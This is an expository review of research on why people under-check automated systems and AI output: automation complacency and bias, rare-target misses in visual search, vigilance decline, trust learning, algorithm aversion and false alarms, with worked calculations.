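Most real checks are tedious, and people have many other reasons to skip them. Roth and colleagues name impatience, boredom and overconfidence as known causes, and designed their task to exclude all three. Every trial took three clicks whichever button a participant chose, so skipping saved no time or effort. Participants had no tedious contract to read. Chance alone decided the payoffs, so they had no skill to overrate.

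This shows that people can check too little even when checking is as quick and easy as skipping the check. The experiment cannot show how much the other causes add outside the laboratory, because a real check may take a minute and a review of AI-written code may take an hour.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that participants put in less effort when an AI made a confident prediction. This could be sensible, since a person has less to add to a confident prediction from a good system. Agarwal and Moehring conclude that the best policy in that setting would let the AI decide the cases where it is confident.

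Overconfidence looks like a poor general explanation of over-reliance. In the same experiment, participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was. A different kind of overconfidence would reduce checking, such as the clerk assuming that she would notice a bad invoice at a glance.

### Has the operator come to believe that the risk is small?

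The most natural explanation is that each uneventful case makes the automation look more reliable, so people see less to gain from checking it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that people raise their estimate of an AI's accuracy after successes and lower it after failures, but that the estimate often lags behind the AI's actual accuracy.

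Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, a preprint, turns the idea into a formula for people who judge claims with an AI assistant. Someone starts with a stated reliability ρ₀, which counts for as much as κ observed verdicts. After n verdicts, of which m proved right, the perceived reliability is

(κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

People become less likely to check a system as they come to see it as more reliable, unless the task cannot be done without a check. Suppose a manual states that an assistant is right 95% of the time, and a user gives that statement as much weight as 50 verdicts she has seen herself. After 50 correct verdicts in a row she thinks the assistant is right 97.5% of the time, and after 200 she thinks 99%, so the manual's warning has lost most of its effect on her.

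In Trattner's setting, every verdict comes with a correct explanation from another source, so the user knows which verdicts were right and can reasonably revise her estimate of the system's accuracy. The accounts clerk has no such source. If she counts every uneventful invoice as a success, her estimate will rise whether or not the program is accurate. Belief updating combined with the feedback trap can therefore leave her wrongly confident in the program. Trattner simulates the model but reports no new data on people.

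Users' own accounts fit this explanation. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, adjusted their oversight to the perceived stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. After repeated success, further checking seemed less worthwhile to them. Some said they had cut back on purpose, while others realised it only afterwards. But people's explanations of their own behaviour are weak evidence of its cause, and someone who checked less merely because they recalled a few good cases might describe it the same way.

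One way to tell the two explanations apart is to ask people for the odds. In general, their estimates are not too low, as they should be if people skip checks because they think faults are rarer than they are. In studies cited by Hertwig and Erev, people who had sampled from the buttons gave estimates of how often the rare event occurred that were about right or slightly too high compared with what they had seen. Erev and Marx (2023), in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, describe this as a paradox, because people tend to overestimate a rare event when they judge its probability yet neglect it when they choose from experience.

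Experience can also change people's choices when they already know the odds. In an experiment that Erev reports, participants chose 25 times between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They could see these odds throughout, but they saw no results for the first five trials. In those trials, they took the gamble 49% of the time. After five more trials with feedback, they took it 65% of the time.

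They may have disbelieved the description and trusted what they saw, but that explanation fits less well with a result from Erev and Marx. Participants chose between a 50% chance of winning 9 and a 50% chance of winning 6, and one option tended to pay when the other did not. Understanding the odds better could only have made them favour the 9, yet feedback made them choose it less often. Someone who relies on a few recent results will sometimes recall a run in which the 6 kept paying.

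Still, this evidence counts mainly against explanations based on beliefs that people can put into words, and asking about a risk can change how people see it. Erev and Marx cite an older study in which participants estimated the chance that a faulty fuel system had stopped a car from starting. The average estimate rose from 15% to 23% when the question listed possible fuel-system problems. A clerk who says, when asked, that the program misses one error in ten may not have that figure in mind late in the afternoon with many invoices left to process. She could still be acting on a kind of belief as she works, but a questionnaire can't measure it without changing it.

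An experiment on AI advice could help separate the explanations. Researchers would record every check, show participants the full outcome of every case, and ask only some of them to estimate the AI's error rate. If those who gave accurate estimates still stopped checking, mistaken beliefs about the error rate could not be the main cause.

### Looking for a pattern

If people rely on a few cases, they may favor the latest ones because those are easiest to remember. Hertwig and colleagues found some support for this in 2004. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. Later studies found little or no such effect.

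Erev reports that in experiments with feedback, three trials after a rare outcome, participants were least likely to make the choice it would have rewarded. They were most likely to make that choice 11 to 16 trials after the outcome. Erev and his colleagues call this the wavy recency effect. If people simply gave the latest outcomes the most weight, they would instead be most careful right after a rare loss and then relax.

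Their explanation is that people look for patterns. Before choosing, a person recalls earlier moments when the last few outcomes looked the same, and picks whatever worked best then. For example, a gamble might gain 1 on 90% of trials and lose 10 on the rest. By the 64th trial, someone who has just seen three gains in a row has about 44 similar moments to recall, while someone who has seen a loss among the last three outcomes has only about five. Often, none of those five was followed by another loss, so the gamble looks good in about 60% of cases, compared with just under 50% after three gains. People are therefore most exposed to the small-sample problem just after something has gone wrong.

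On this account, people rely on small samples because they have a useful habit of going by similar past cases. Erev gives the example of a repeating sequence, −1, −1, −1, +2. After three losses, anyone can see that the next result will probably be +2, but averaging over the whole history would miss it. The outcomes in these experiments were independent draws, so there was no pattern to find. But faults in real automation often cluster, for example when a supplier changes its invoice format, and a clerk who goes by similar past cases may then do better than one who averages over all of them.

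Pattern-seeking may therefore explain why people rely on small samples. It is compatible with the naive sampler on the average rate of checking but differs on timing, because random recall cannot produce a wave. Real failures may also have a more immediate effect than losses in the laboratory. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* recalled that an AI had cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it" and prompted more verification. An invented citation is much more informative than an unlucky draw from a button because it shows what kind of mistake the system makes, so a sensible person would change her behaviour at once.

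### How much weight the experiments can bear

Participants in the contract problem earned about half a US cent per point, plus roughly $7 for showing up. Someone who checked on all 100 trials could expect to earn 10 points (about 5 cents) more than someone who never checked. With so little at stake, indifference could explain why people did not check every time, but indifferent people should have checked about half the time in all three problems.

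The payoffs were also so close that it was hard to tell from outcomes which option was better. Over 100 trials, checking beats continuing only if at least 10 trials have a hidden charge, which happens with a probability of about 55%. Even a participant who remembered every trial and compared the totals would have had only about a 55% chance of concluding that checking was worthwhile. The observed 41% should therefore be compared with roughly 55%, rather than with the 100% that full knowledge of the odds would justify.

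The 41% is also fairly close to an even split. Roth and colleagues calculated when planning the studies that if people had no preference, the average rate would fall between 38% and 62% in 99% of experiments. The result for the contract problem is inside that range, and those for the driving and hotel problems are just outside it. The finding that people check too little, which matters most for safety, is therefore the weaker one on its own. The contrast between the problems is more convincing, because checking rose from 41% to 64% when it usually gave the better outcome. The students who tried buttons in 2004 also neglected rare losses, and by a wider margin.

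Roth and colleagues list the simplicity of their task as its main shortcoming. Participants faced the same problem repeatedly, with immediate and complete feedback, in a session of less than half an hour. They did not supervise a machine, had no other work to do and were not accountable to anyone for missed faults. A loss on one trial in ten is also far more common than most failures that operators are supposed to catch.

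Some of these differences may matter less than they seem to. Roth and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made only one choice a day and still gave rare events too little weight, and another in which saving time had about the same effect as saving money. The missing feedback would probably make things worse in a real office, because it adds the trap to the sampling problem. Responsibility for somebody's life might have the opposite effect, but these experiments don't measure it.

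Checking rates in the contract problem also varied widely between people, and half the participants checked on 35% of trials or fewer. When Roth and colleagues fitted the model to each person separately, the best value of K was 9 for the median participant but ranged from 1 to at least 55. Someone with a K of 1 does whatever would have worked on a single recalled trial, while someone with a K of 55 recalls 28 trials on average, usually including a few charges.

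## How well do people catch failures when they are still watching?

In Roth and colleagues' contract problem, checking always worked, because anyone who pressed the button on a bad trial escaped the hidden charge. Real checks sometimes fail, which is why the formula p × d × L includes d, the chance that the person checking finds a fault that is there. The accounts clerk example treated d as fixed at 80%, but experiments on monitoring and visual search suggest that it can change. People who are still looking tend to find a smaller share of the faults when a machine shares the job or when faults are rare.

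### Watching a machine while busy with something else

The flight simulation that prompted Moray's objection ran for four 30-minute sessions. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh kept the monitoring routine's reliability constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and switched it between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were worse at catching the routine's failures than those with changing reliability.

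*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that participants caught over 70% of malfunctions when they monitored by hand, so the workload alone did not make the job impossible. Participants also detected malfunctions very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, which suggests the malfunctions were not hard to see. Some of the routines whose reliability stayed constant were unreliable, so frequent failures were not enough to keep people alert. The change in reliability itself seems to have helped.

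Gouraud and colleagues cite several eye-tracking studies in which operators looked at the raw readings less often when automation handled a task than when they did it themselves. Moray could argue that this is a sensible use of limited attention, but the attention that automation frees does not always go to other work. In a simulator study by Casner and Schooler, pilots flying an approach thought more about unrelated matters at higher levels of automation when they had no tasks to perform with the system, although they could have used the time to plan the rest of the flight. People also detect fewer signals when their minds wander, so they may look straight at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Gouraud and colleagues suspect that mind wandering and complacency are linked, but they leave open which one leads to the other.

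*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, by Farrell and Lewandowsky, explains complacency as something operators learn. Its connectionist model is a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. While the automation is working, the correct response to a malfunction is to do nothing, so the operator gradually learns to do nothing. An operator with several tasks also has to divide learning among them. On this account, operators can become complacent without ever deciding to trust the machine.

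### An aid that helps overall and adds new errors

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on her research with Kathleen Mosier, compared people's responses to the same events with and without an automated aid. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

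Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the gauges or the map contradicted each one. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

The aid still improved the total score:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
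|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct announcement | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is calculated from the other averages.) With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the twelve events that the aid got wrong. If an error on one of those twelve did more than 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the students would have been better off without the aid. The table also mixes two ways of scoring. On the six silent events, Skitka counted any response as a success, even the wrong button, because it showed that the student had noticed something. On the 88 ordinary events, students had to respond correctly. This difference helps explain why people without the aid seem to have done better on the silent events than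 on the ordinary ones.

Overrating the aid does not explain the misses, because students underestimated its reliability on average. They guessed that it announced 81% of events and gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both. Students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, and those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more. But they answered these questions after the flights, and a student who had caught more of the aid's failures would naturally report a higher failure rate.

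Skitka then added a second person. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped to watch and did multiplication problems. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, and pairs did not do significantly better than individuals. If two people had each missed 31% of events independently, they would both have missed only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. An improvement that large should have shown up with 48 crews of each kind, but a small one might not have.

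Neither displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction nor telling students that they must verify reduced errors. Students who had both kinds of error explained to them in advance followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. A wrong instruction gives a forewarned person something to check at that moment, but when the aid gives no alert, she has to remember to look without a cue.

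These were students with a few minutes of practice, but experienced pilots have the same problem. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. The pilots were used to glass cockpits, which present flight information on computer displays. Telling some of them they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Those who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, though something else about these pilots may explain both. Gouraud and colleagues also cite an analysis of incident reports aviation staff had submitted to NASA. Of the incidents in which the analysts suspected over-reliance on automation, 77% involved a probable failure of vigilance. Such reports help explain what went wrong on bad flights, but not how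 often pilots watch too little on flights where nothing happens.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found automation bias in experts and teams, and argued that attention plays a central role in both complacency and automation bias. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with Skitka's results if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the students who had heard about the errors still followed more than two wrong instructions out of six.

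However, some misses may have little to do with users' attention to the machine or how they regard it. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about why users of alerting systems miss things, and so lead to remedies that don't work.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This prevalence effect doesn't require automation, but a good automated check creates the conditions for it by removing most of the faults before a person looks. In the invented cancer program from the first section, there were five cancers in the 1,000 scans but only one in the 901 unmarked scans.

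Multiplying the machine's miss rate by the person's can therefore be misleading. Suppose a program misses 20% of dangerous items, and a person misses 7% when tested on images half of which contain dangerous items. Multiplying the two gives a combined miss rate of 1.4%. But if the person misses 30% once the program has made dangerous items rare, the combined rate is 6%, more than four times as high. It could be higher still if the items the program misses are also hard for people to spot.

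Wolfe and his colleagues reported further experiments in 2007, including searches of simulated baggage X-rays. They concluded that rarity mainly changes how much evidence people require before reporting a target, and does not make them worse at telling targets from harmless objects. Signal detection theory, which treats perception as a decision based on noisy evidence, distinguishes between these two effects.

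Suppose each image gives a baggage screener an impression of danger that can be placed on a numerical scale. Impressions from safe bags average 0 and those from dangerous bags average 3, and both vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The screener reports danger when the impression is above a threshold t. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then

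miss rate = Φ(t − 3)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

With t at 1.5, halfway between the averages, the screener misses 6.7% of dangerous bags and raises a false alarm on 6.7% of safe ones. If she raises t to 2.5, she misses 31% and raises a false alarm on 0.6%. She can still tell dangerous bags from safe ones as well as before, but she now needs stronger evidence to call one dangerous. The averages are invented to give roughly Wolfe's miss rates.

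If 10 bags in 1,000 are dangerous, the change has this effect:

| Threshold | Dangerous bags missed | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 66 | 67 |
| 2.5 | 3.1 | 6 | 9 |

The higher threshold removes 60 false alarms at the price of 2.4 more missed bags. It is therefore an improvement only if missing a dangerous bag is less than about 25 times as bad as searching a safe one. In general, if p is the share of dangerous bags, the best threshold in this example is

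t = 1.5 + ⅓ × ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

If p is 1% and both kinds of error are equally bad, the formula gives a threshold of 3.03, at which the screener would miss about half the dangerous bags. A person who only wants to be right as often as possible would therefore miss many rare targets. In real baggage screening, a missed bomb is far more than 25 times as bad as an unnecessary search, so the screener should keep a low threshold however rare bombs are. Wolfe's team tried several ways to get people to adopt a better threshold, but most failed.

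Rarity also affects how long people look. When targets were rare in the 2005 experiment, people took less time to answer that an image contained none. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert later described the point at which a searcher gives up as separate from the threshold. A screener who gives up early may never look at the weapon, while one with a high threshold may look at it and decide that it's a hairdryer.

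Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suggested in 2007 that people missed many targets because they had got used to pressing "no" and did so before they had finished looking. When participants could correct their previous answer, most of the prevalence effect disappeared. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe tested more difficult searches and found that people often missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Hasty responses therefore explain some misses, particularly in simple displays, but not all of them.

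If the detection rate d falls as faults become rarer, checking stops being worthwhile at a higher fault rate than the earlier formula gives. When 0.3% of invoices contain an error, a clerk who spots 80% of errors saves an average of 1.2 minutes per one-minute check. If she spots only 60% because errors are rare, she saves 0.9 minutes, which is less than the check takes.

### Estimating how often the machine fails

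To set a sensible threshold, an operator needs to estimate how likely a fault is. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, examined how people form such estimates. They reanalysed three experiments with 240 students who classified ships on a simulated surveillance display. For each ship, a student chose one of six types, saw an automated recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the correct answer. The student then moved a slider to show how likely they thought the automation was to be right about the next ship.

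Each student judged 120 or 160 ships. In most conditions the automation's reliability changed without warning, for example from 95% to 55% after 40 ships and back again after another 40. The students' estimates of its reliability followed these changes but lagged and did not catch up completely. The estimates also shifted sharply with the latest result.

Strickland and colleagues fitted seven learning models to each student's estimates, along with a baseline in which the student learned nothing. One model gives every past case the same weight, as Trattner's formula for perceived reliability does. Another, the delta rule, moves the estimate part of the way towards each new result:

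new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the automation was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. A "two-kernel" version keeps a slow estimate and a fast one. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the gap between them exceeds a threshold, which suggests that something has changed. Three other models rely on selected memories, and the last one changes the estimate only when there is enough evidence that it is wrong.

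The two-kernel model did best in seven of the eight experimental conditions, judged by a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The exception was due to one student with an unusual pattern of answers. Average slow learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 across conditions, and average fast rates from 0.11 to 0.44. At a rate of 0.03, an estimate moves halfway to a new level of reliability after about 23 cases and 70% of the way after 40. Moving halfway takes 69 cases at a slow rate of 0.01 and two at a fast rate of 0.35.

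Suppose a student's slow and fast estimates are both 90%, with learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35, which are typical of one of the conditions. She reports the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than 31 percentage points, in which case she reports the fast one. After one error by the automation, the slow estimate is 87% and the fast one 59%, so she reports 87%. After a second error in a row, they are 85% and 38%, so she reports 38%. One correct classification then raises the fast estimate to 60%, which is within 31 points of the slow one, so she reports 85% again. She reacts quickly to a possible breakdown, but a single success restores most of her confidence.

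People differed widely, which the averages don't show. Among students whose estimates were clearly fitted best by one model, the two-kernel version fitted best for 17% to 48%, depending on the condition, and the no-learning baseline for 7% to 47%. The baseline's share was highest when reliability had dropped only slightly. The equal-weight model fitted best for at most 9%, which is evidence against Trattner's formula, at least when reliability can change.

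The pattern-matching account of choice from Erev's experiments also fit these results poorly. Each block of ships contained a fixed number of automation errors, so after one error the next classification was slightly more likely to be right. A student who had learned this pattern would have raised her estimate after an error, but students generally lowered theirs. However, Strickland and colleagues modelled the estimates rather than the decisions to accept advice, and people may judge a machine's reliability differently from how they choose whether to rely on it. The slider also returned to 50% before every estimate, which could have pulled answers towards the middle.

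The automation in these experiments was wrong at least 5% of the time, but most failures that matter are much rarer. If the delta rule also holds for rare faults, a person with a learning rate of 0.03 who sees a fault in 0.5% of cases will underestimate the fault rate nearly three-quarters of the time, because her estimate jumps after each fault and drops below the true rate again about 60 cases later. This makes her much like someone who consults only a few remembered cases, as in the naive sampler. To update her estimate this way, she also needs to know the result of every case, as these students did. The students had only one task, whereas a busy operator may stop updating her estimate altogether.

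### Time on watch and tiredness

People also get worse at monitoring the longer they do it. Norman Mackworth demonstrated this vigilance decrement in 1948 with a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. Observers missed roughly one double step in six during the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Gouraud and colleagues cite later evidence that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours, and that monitoring is stressful and mentally demanding even though the observer appears to do very little.

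Fatigue, from lack of sleep or a long day's work, is a broader problem. It can make someone slow and careless at tasks that have nothing to do with monitoring, whereas a well-rested observer can show a vigilance decrement within half an hour. All these effects lead to the same missed signal, but researchers can separate them by changing one condition at a time:

| Effect | What brings it on | Comparison that isolates it |
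|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | A machine that shares the monitoring, usually while other tasks compete for attention | The same task for the same length of time, with and without the machine |
| Prevalence effect | Few targets | The same kind of images, with different shares containing a target |
| Vigilance decrement | Time on watch | Early and late periods with the same rate of targets |
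| Fatigue | Long work or lack of sleep | Rested and tired people on the same task |

Time on watch cannot explain the difference between Skitka's groups, because both did the same flights. The students without an aid noticed 97% of the six critical events in a session with over an hour of flying. Their task was easier than Mackworth's in one respect, because something needed a response every 40 seconds on average. Time on watch also cannot explain the gap between the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups in the 1993 simulation, because both had been working equally long when it appeared.

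Outside the laboratory, these effects can occur together. A radiologist near the end of a long list may be tired, may have searched for hours and found very little, and may know that a program has already looked at the scans. Any of these could cause a miss. A break might help with tiredness, but cancers would still be as rare in the next batch.

### Output that is nearly always right

Checking AI-written text or code is much like these searches, because most of it is correct and an error may look like everything around it. Like Skitka's students, the fact-checkers in Agarwal and Moehring's 2025 study trusted the machine too little overall, but they still put in less effort when its confidence was high.

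The learning models above treat all failures alike, but some AI errors, such as the invented citation in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), show people what kind of mistake to look for. Strickland and colleagues point to related work on how people learn the conditions under which an automated system fails. Someone who knows that an assistant invents citations but gets arithmetic right can focus on checking the citations, where errors are more common. She may then be slower to notice a new kind of mistake in the parts she has learned to trust.

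The share of rare errors that people catch is hard to measure. To estimate a miss rate of about 30% to within 10 percentage points, an experimenter needs roughly 80 faulty outputs. Participants would have to check about 160 outputs if half were faulty, but about 8,000 if only 1% were, which would take more than 130 hours at a minute each. Experimenters therefore have good reason to plant errors far more often than users would meet them. But if the prevalence effect applies to AI output as it does to baggage screening, people in such experiments will catch a larger share of the errors than they would in ordinary use.

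## Why do people take up automated aids, and why do some abandon them?

In the monitoring experiments, the experimenters gave people an automated aid. Elsewhere, people can often decline an aid, switch it off or ignore its output, and some do so even when it would improve their results. Their reasons change with experience, because a new user has only a description of the aid and general ideas about machines, while an established user has also seen it fail.

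### Before the first use

People seem to expect a lot from machines they have never used. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) gave students at Cameron University in Oklahoma an automated aid for spotting camouflaged soldiers in photographs. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students who heard the explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted. The researchers suggested that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so they notice and remember its errors.

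Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported a similar early preference in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. In several of their experiments, people estimated a quantity, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. They moved further towards the second estimate when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals with forecasting experience relied less on the algorithm than laypeople did, and this made them less accurate.

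People may therefore trust a machine's judgement over a stranger's, but not over their own. This matters for safety checks because an operator who doesn't trust the program usually relies on her own judgement instead.

### Background in AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) proposed in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that reliance on AI first rises and then falls as people learn about it. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who know a little would trust it too much, and those who know a lot would rely on it about as much as it deserves. They tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

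Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some or all of the identifying features were hidden. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained. They also scored each participant's background in AI using quiz questions, exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and AI applications.

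People with the lowest background scores had a 20% chance of switching their answer after an AI recommendation, compared with 25% for those with middle scores and 16% for those with the highest. Participants also seemed to hold machines and people to different standards. They switched more often on a human analyst's advice than on an AI's when the source was well tested, but more often on the AI's when the source was still in testing.

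The fall at high background scores is less certain than the rise before it. Horowitz and Kahn's published coefficients give 16% for a background score of 1, but the highest score in their summary of the sample is 0.86. At that score the same equation gives about 19%, close to the curve's starting value. The fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so relatively few people determine its shape beyond the peak.

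A high rate of switching also does not by itself show over-reliance. If half the recommendations were wrong, as the design implies, the advice was only slightly less accurate than the participants themselves, who averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice. Among people who did badly in practice, switches that changed whether they were right were improvements only about half the time for those with little background in AI, but nearly 70% of the time for those with a lot. People who know more about AI may therefore be better at choosing when to follow it. However, the researchers did not assign anyone's background, so something else about these people could explain the difference.

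### After a visible mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested how people respond when they see a machine make mistakes. In the first of five studies, 361 people and a statistical model used the same application data to predict the class percentiles of real business students. Some participants first made 15 predictions, some saw 15 of the model's, some did both, and the rest did neither. The first three groups saw the true result each time. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the true result.

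People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even though it did better than they did. Among those who saw both sets of predictions, the model was off by an average of 23.1 percentiles and the participants by 26.7. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who could compare the two saw the model do better. Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing their own errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. People who were equally confident in both usually bet on the human.

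Participants had good reason to lose confidence in this model. It was only slightly more accurate than predicting the 50th percentile for every student, which would be off by about 25 percentiles on average. Their mistake was to keep betting on their own predictions, which were less accurate than the model's.

In another of the studies, the model was much better. The 1,036 participants predicted how US states ranked from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers. Their average error was 8.3 ranks, compared with 4.4 for the model and 12.5 for always guessing the middle. People who had seen the model's predictions were still less likely to choose it than people who had not. Their confidence in it was about a third of a point lower on a five-point scale, compared with more than half a point in the business-student study. In an earlier, smaller version of the airline study, the effect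 among people who had seen the model make better predictions was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. Seeing a model make errors therefore seems to reduce support even for good models, though perhaps by less than for poor ones.

Pride in one's own work is only part of the explanation. When participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, seeing the model make errors still made them less likely to choose it. But overall they chose the model more often than participants who were choosing between its predictions and their own.

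People become much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its output, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). In their first study, they asked 288 people to predict how high-school students had scored on a maths test, and told all of them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

| What people could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
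|---|---|
| Use its predictions unchanged | 32% |
| Overrule 10 of its 20 predictions | 73% |
| Move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

People who could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 4.7 on average. In a later study, the size of the permitted change did not affect how many people chose the model. Both groups that could make changes earned more than the group that couldn't, mainly because more of them used the model.

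Only a third of people chose the fixed model, although none of them had seen it fail. Evidently, a stated error rate can also put people off, which counts against the idea that everyone starts out expecting perfection. The remedy is also hard to apply to alarms, because an operator either acts on an alarm or doesn't, whereas a forecaster can change a number slightly.

Longer experience can reduce the aversion. Ibrahim Filiz and colleagues (2021) had people predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with the help of a program that was right 70% of the time. Most people were right less often on their own. Feedback after every round gave them a better idea of their own success rate, and their aversion to the program declined. In the 2015 studies, by contrast, participants saw at most 15 results and then made a single choice that they couldn't reverse.

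### When most alarms are false

False alarms are also visible mistakes by a warning system. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments in which he warned volunteers of an approaching electric shock, cancelled it, and later warned them again. They showed less fear the second time. He argued that each false alarm makes the next warning less credible.

Even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Let p be the share of cases that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm, and f the share of safe cases that do. Then

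share of alarms that are true = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a detector catches 99% of dangerous cases and gives a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 cases, it would give these alarms:

| Dangerous cases | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

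The detector is equally good in every row. If 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous, half its alarms would be true only if it gave a false alarm on about 1 safe case in 10,000.

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. When 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, an alarm raises the chance of danger to 9%. If responding always averts the danger, the operator should respond whenever the danger would do more than about 11 times as much harm as an unnecessary response.

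She may learn otherwise from her own experience. There is a roughly even chance that her first seven alarms will all be false. If she behaved like the naive sampler, recalling between one and nine past alarms and responding only if at least one was true, she would respond to about 36% of alarms. If danger were present in 1 case in 10,000, she would respond to about 5%.

False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance in Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's gauge-monitoring experiment (2007). Misses seemed to reduce only reliance, and they harmed overall performance less. One possible reason is that operators notice false alarms but notice a miss only if they spot the fault themselves.

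False alarms don't always have this effect on professionals. In a 2009 study, Christopher Wickens and colleagues analysed 497 alerts of possible mid-air conflicts from five US air traffic control centres. About 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts without a response, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers had often begun to redirect an aircraft before the alert sounded. Because they were watching the traffic themselves, they could judge an alert by the situation rather than by how earlier alerts had turned out.

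### Learning to reject good advice

Many automated aids recommend an option instead of sounding an alarm. Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024), in *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, studied how 100 trials of experience affect people's willingness to follow such recommendations.

In their first study, 180 people chose between two buttons, one labeled "recommended default for most users". The buttons swapped sides at random, so the label was the only way to tell them apart. After each choice, participants saw what both buttons had paid.

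The recommended button paid 0.1 points more per trial on average in both groups. For one group, it paid exactly 0.1 points more every time. For the other, it paid 1 point less on 90% of trials and 10 points more on the remaining 10%, like a precaution that is usually unnecessary.

| | Recommended button always slightly better | Recommended button usually slightly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: participants click the recommended button | 88% accepted | 36% accepted |
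| Study 2: the computer preselects it | 89% accepted | 33% accepted |

Most participants accepted the recommendation at first. About 73% did so in Study 1, and 90% did in Study 2, where they had to act to refuse it. But in Study 2, acceptance fell to 38% by the third trial in the group whose recommended option was usually slightly worse.

Without a label, people could only have guessed, and they would have picked the better button half the time. When the precaution was usually unnecessary, the recommendation led people to do worse than if they had guessed, because it gave them a rule they could learn to reject.

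The loss was only about 1.4 points over 100 trials in Study 1. The payoffs were also as close as in the hidden-charge problem from *Click Or Skip*, so even someone with a perfect memory would have favoured the better option only about 55% of the time. The rates of 36% and 33% are still well below that 55%.

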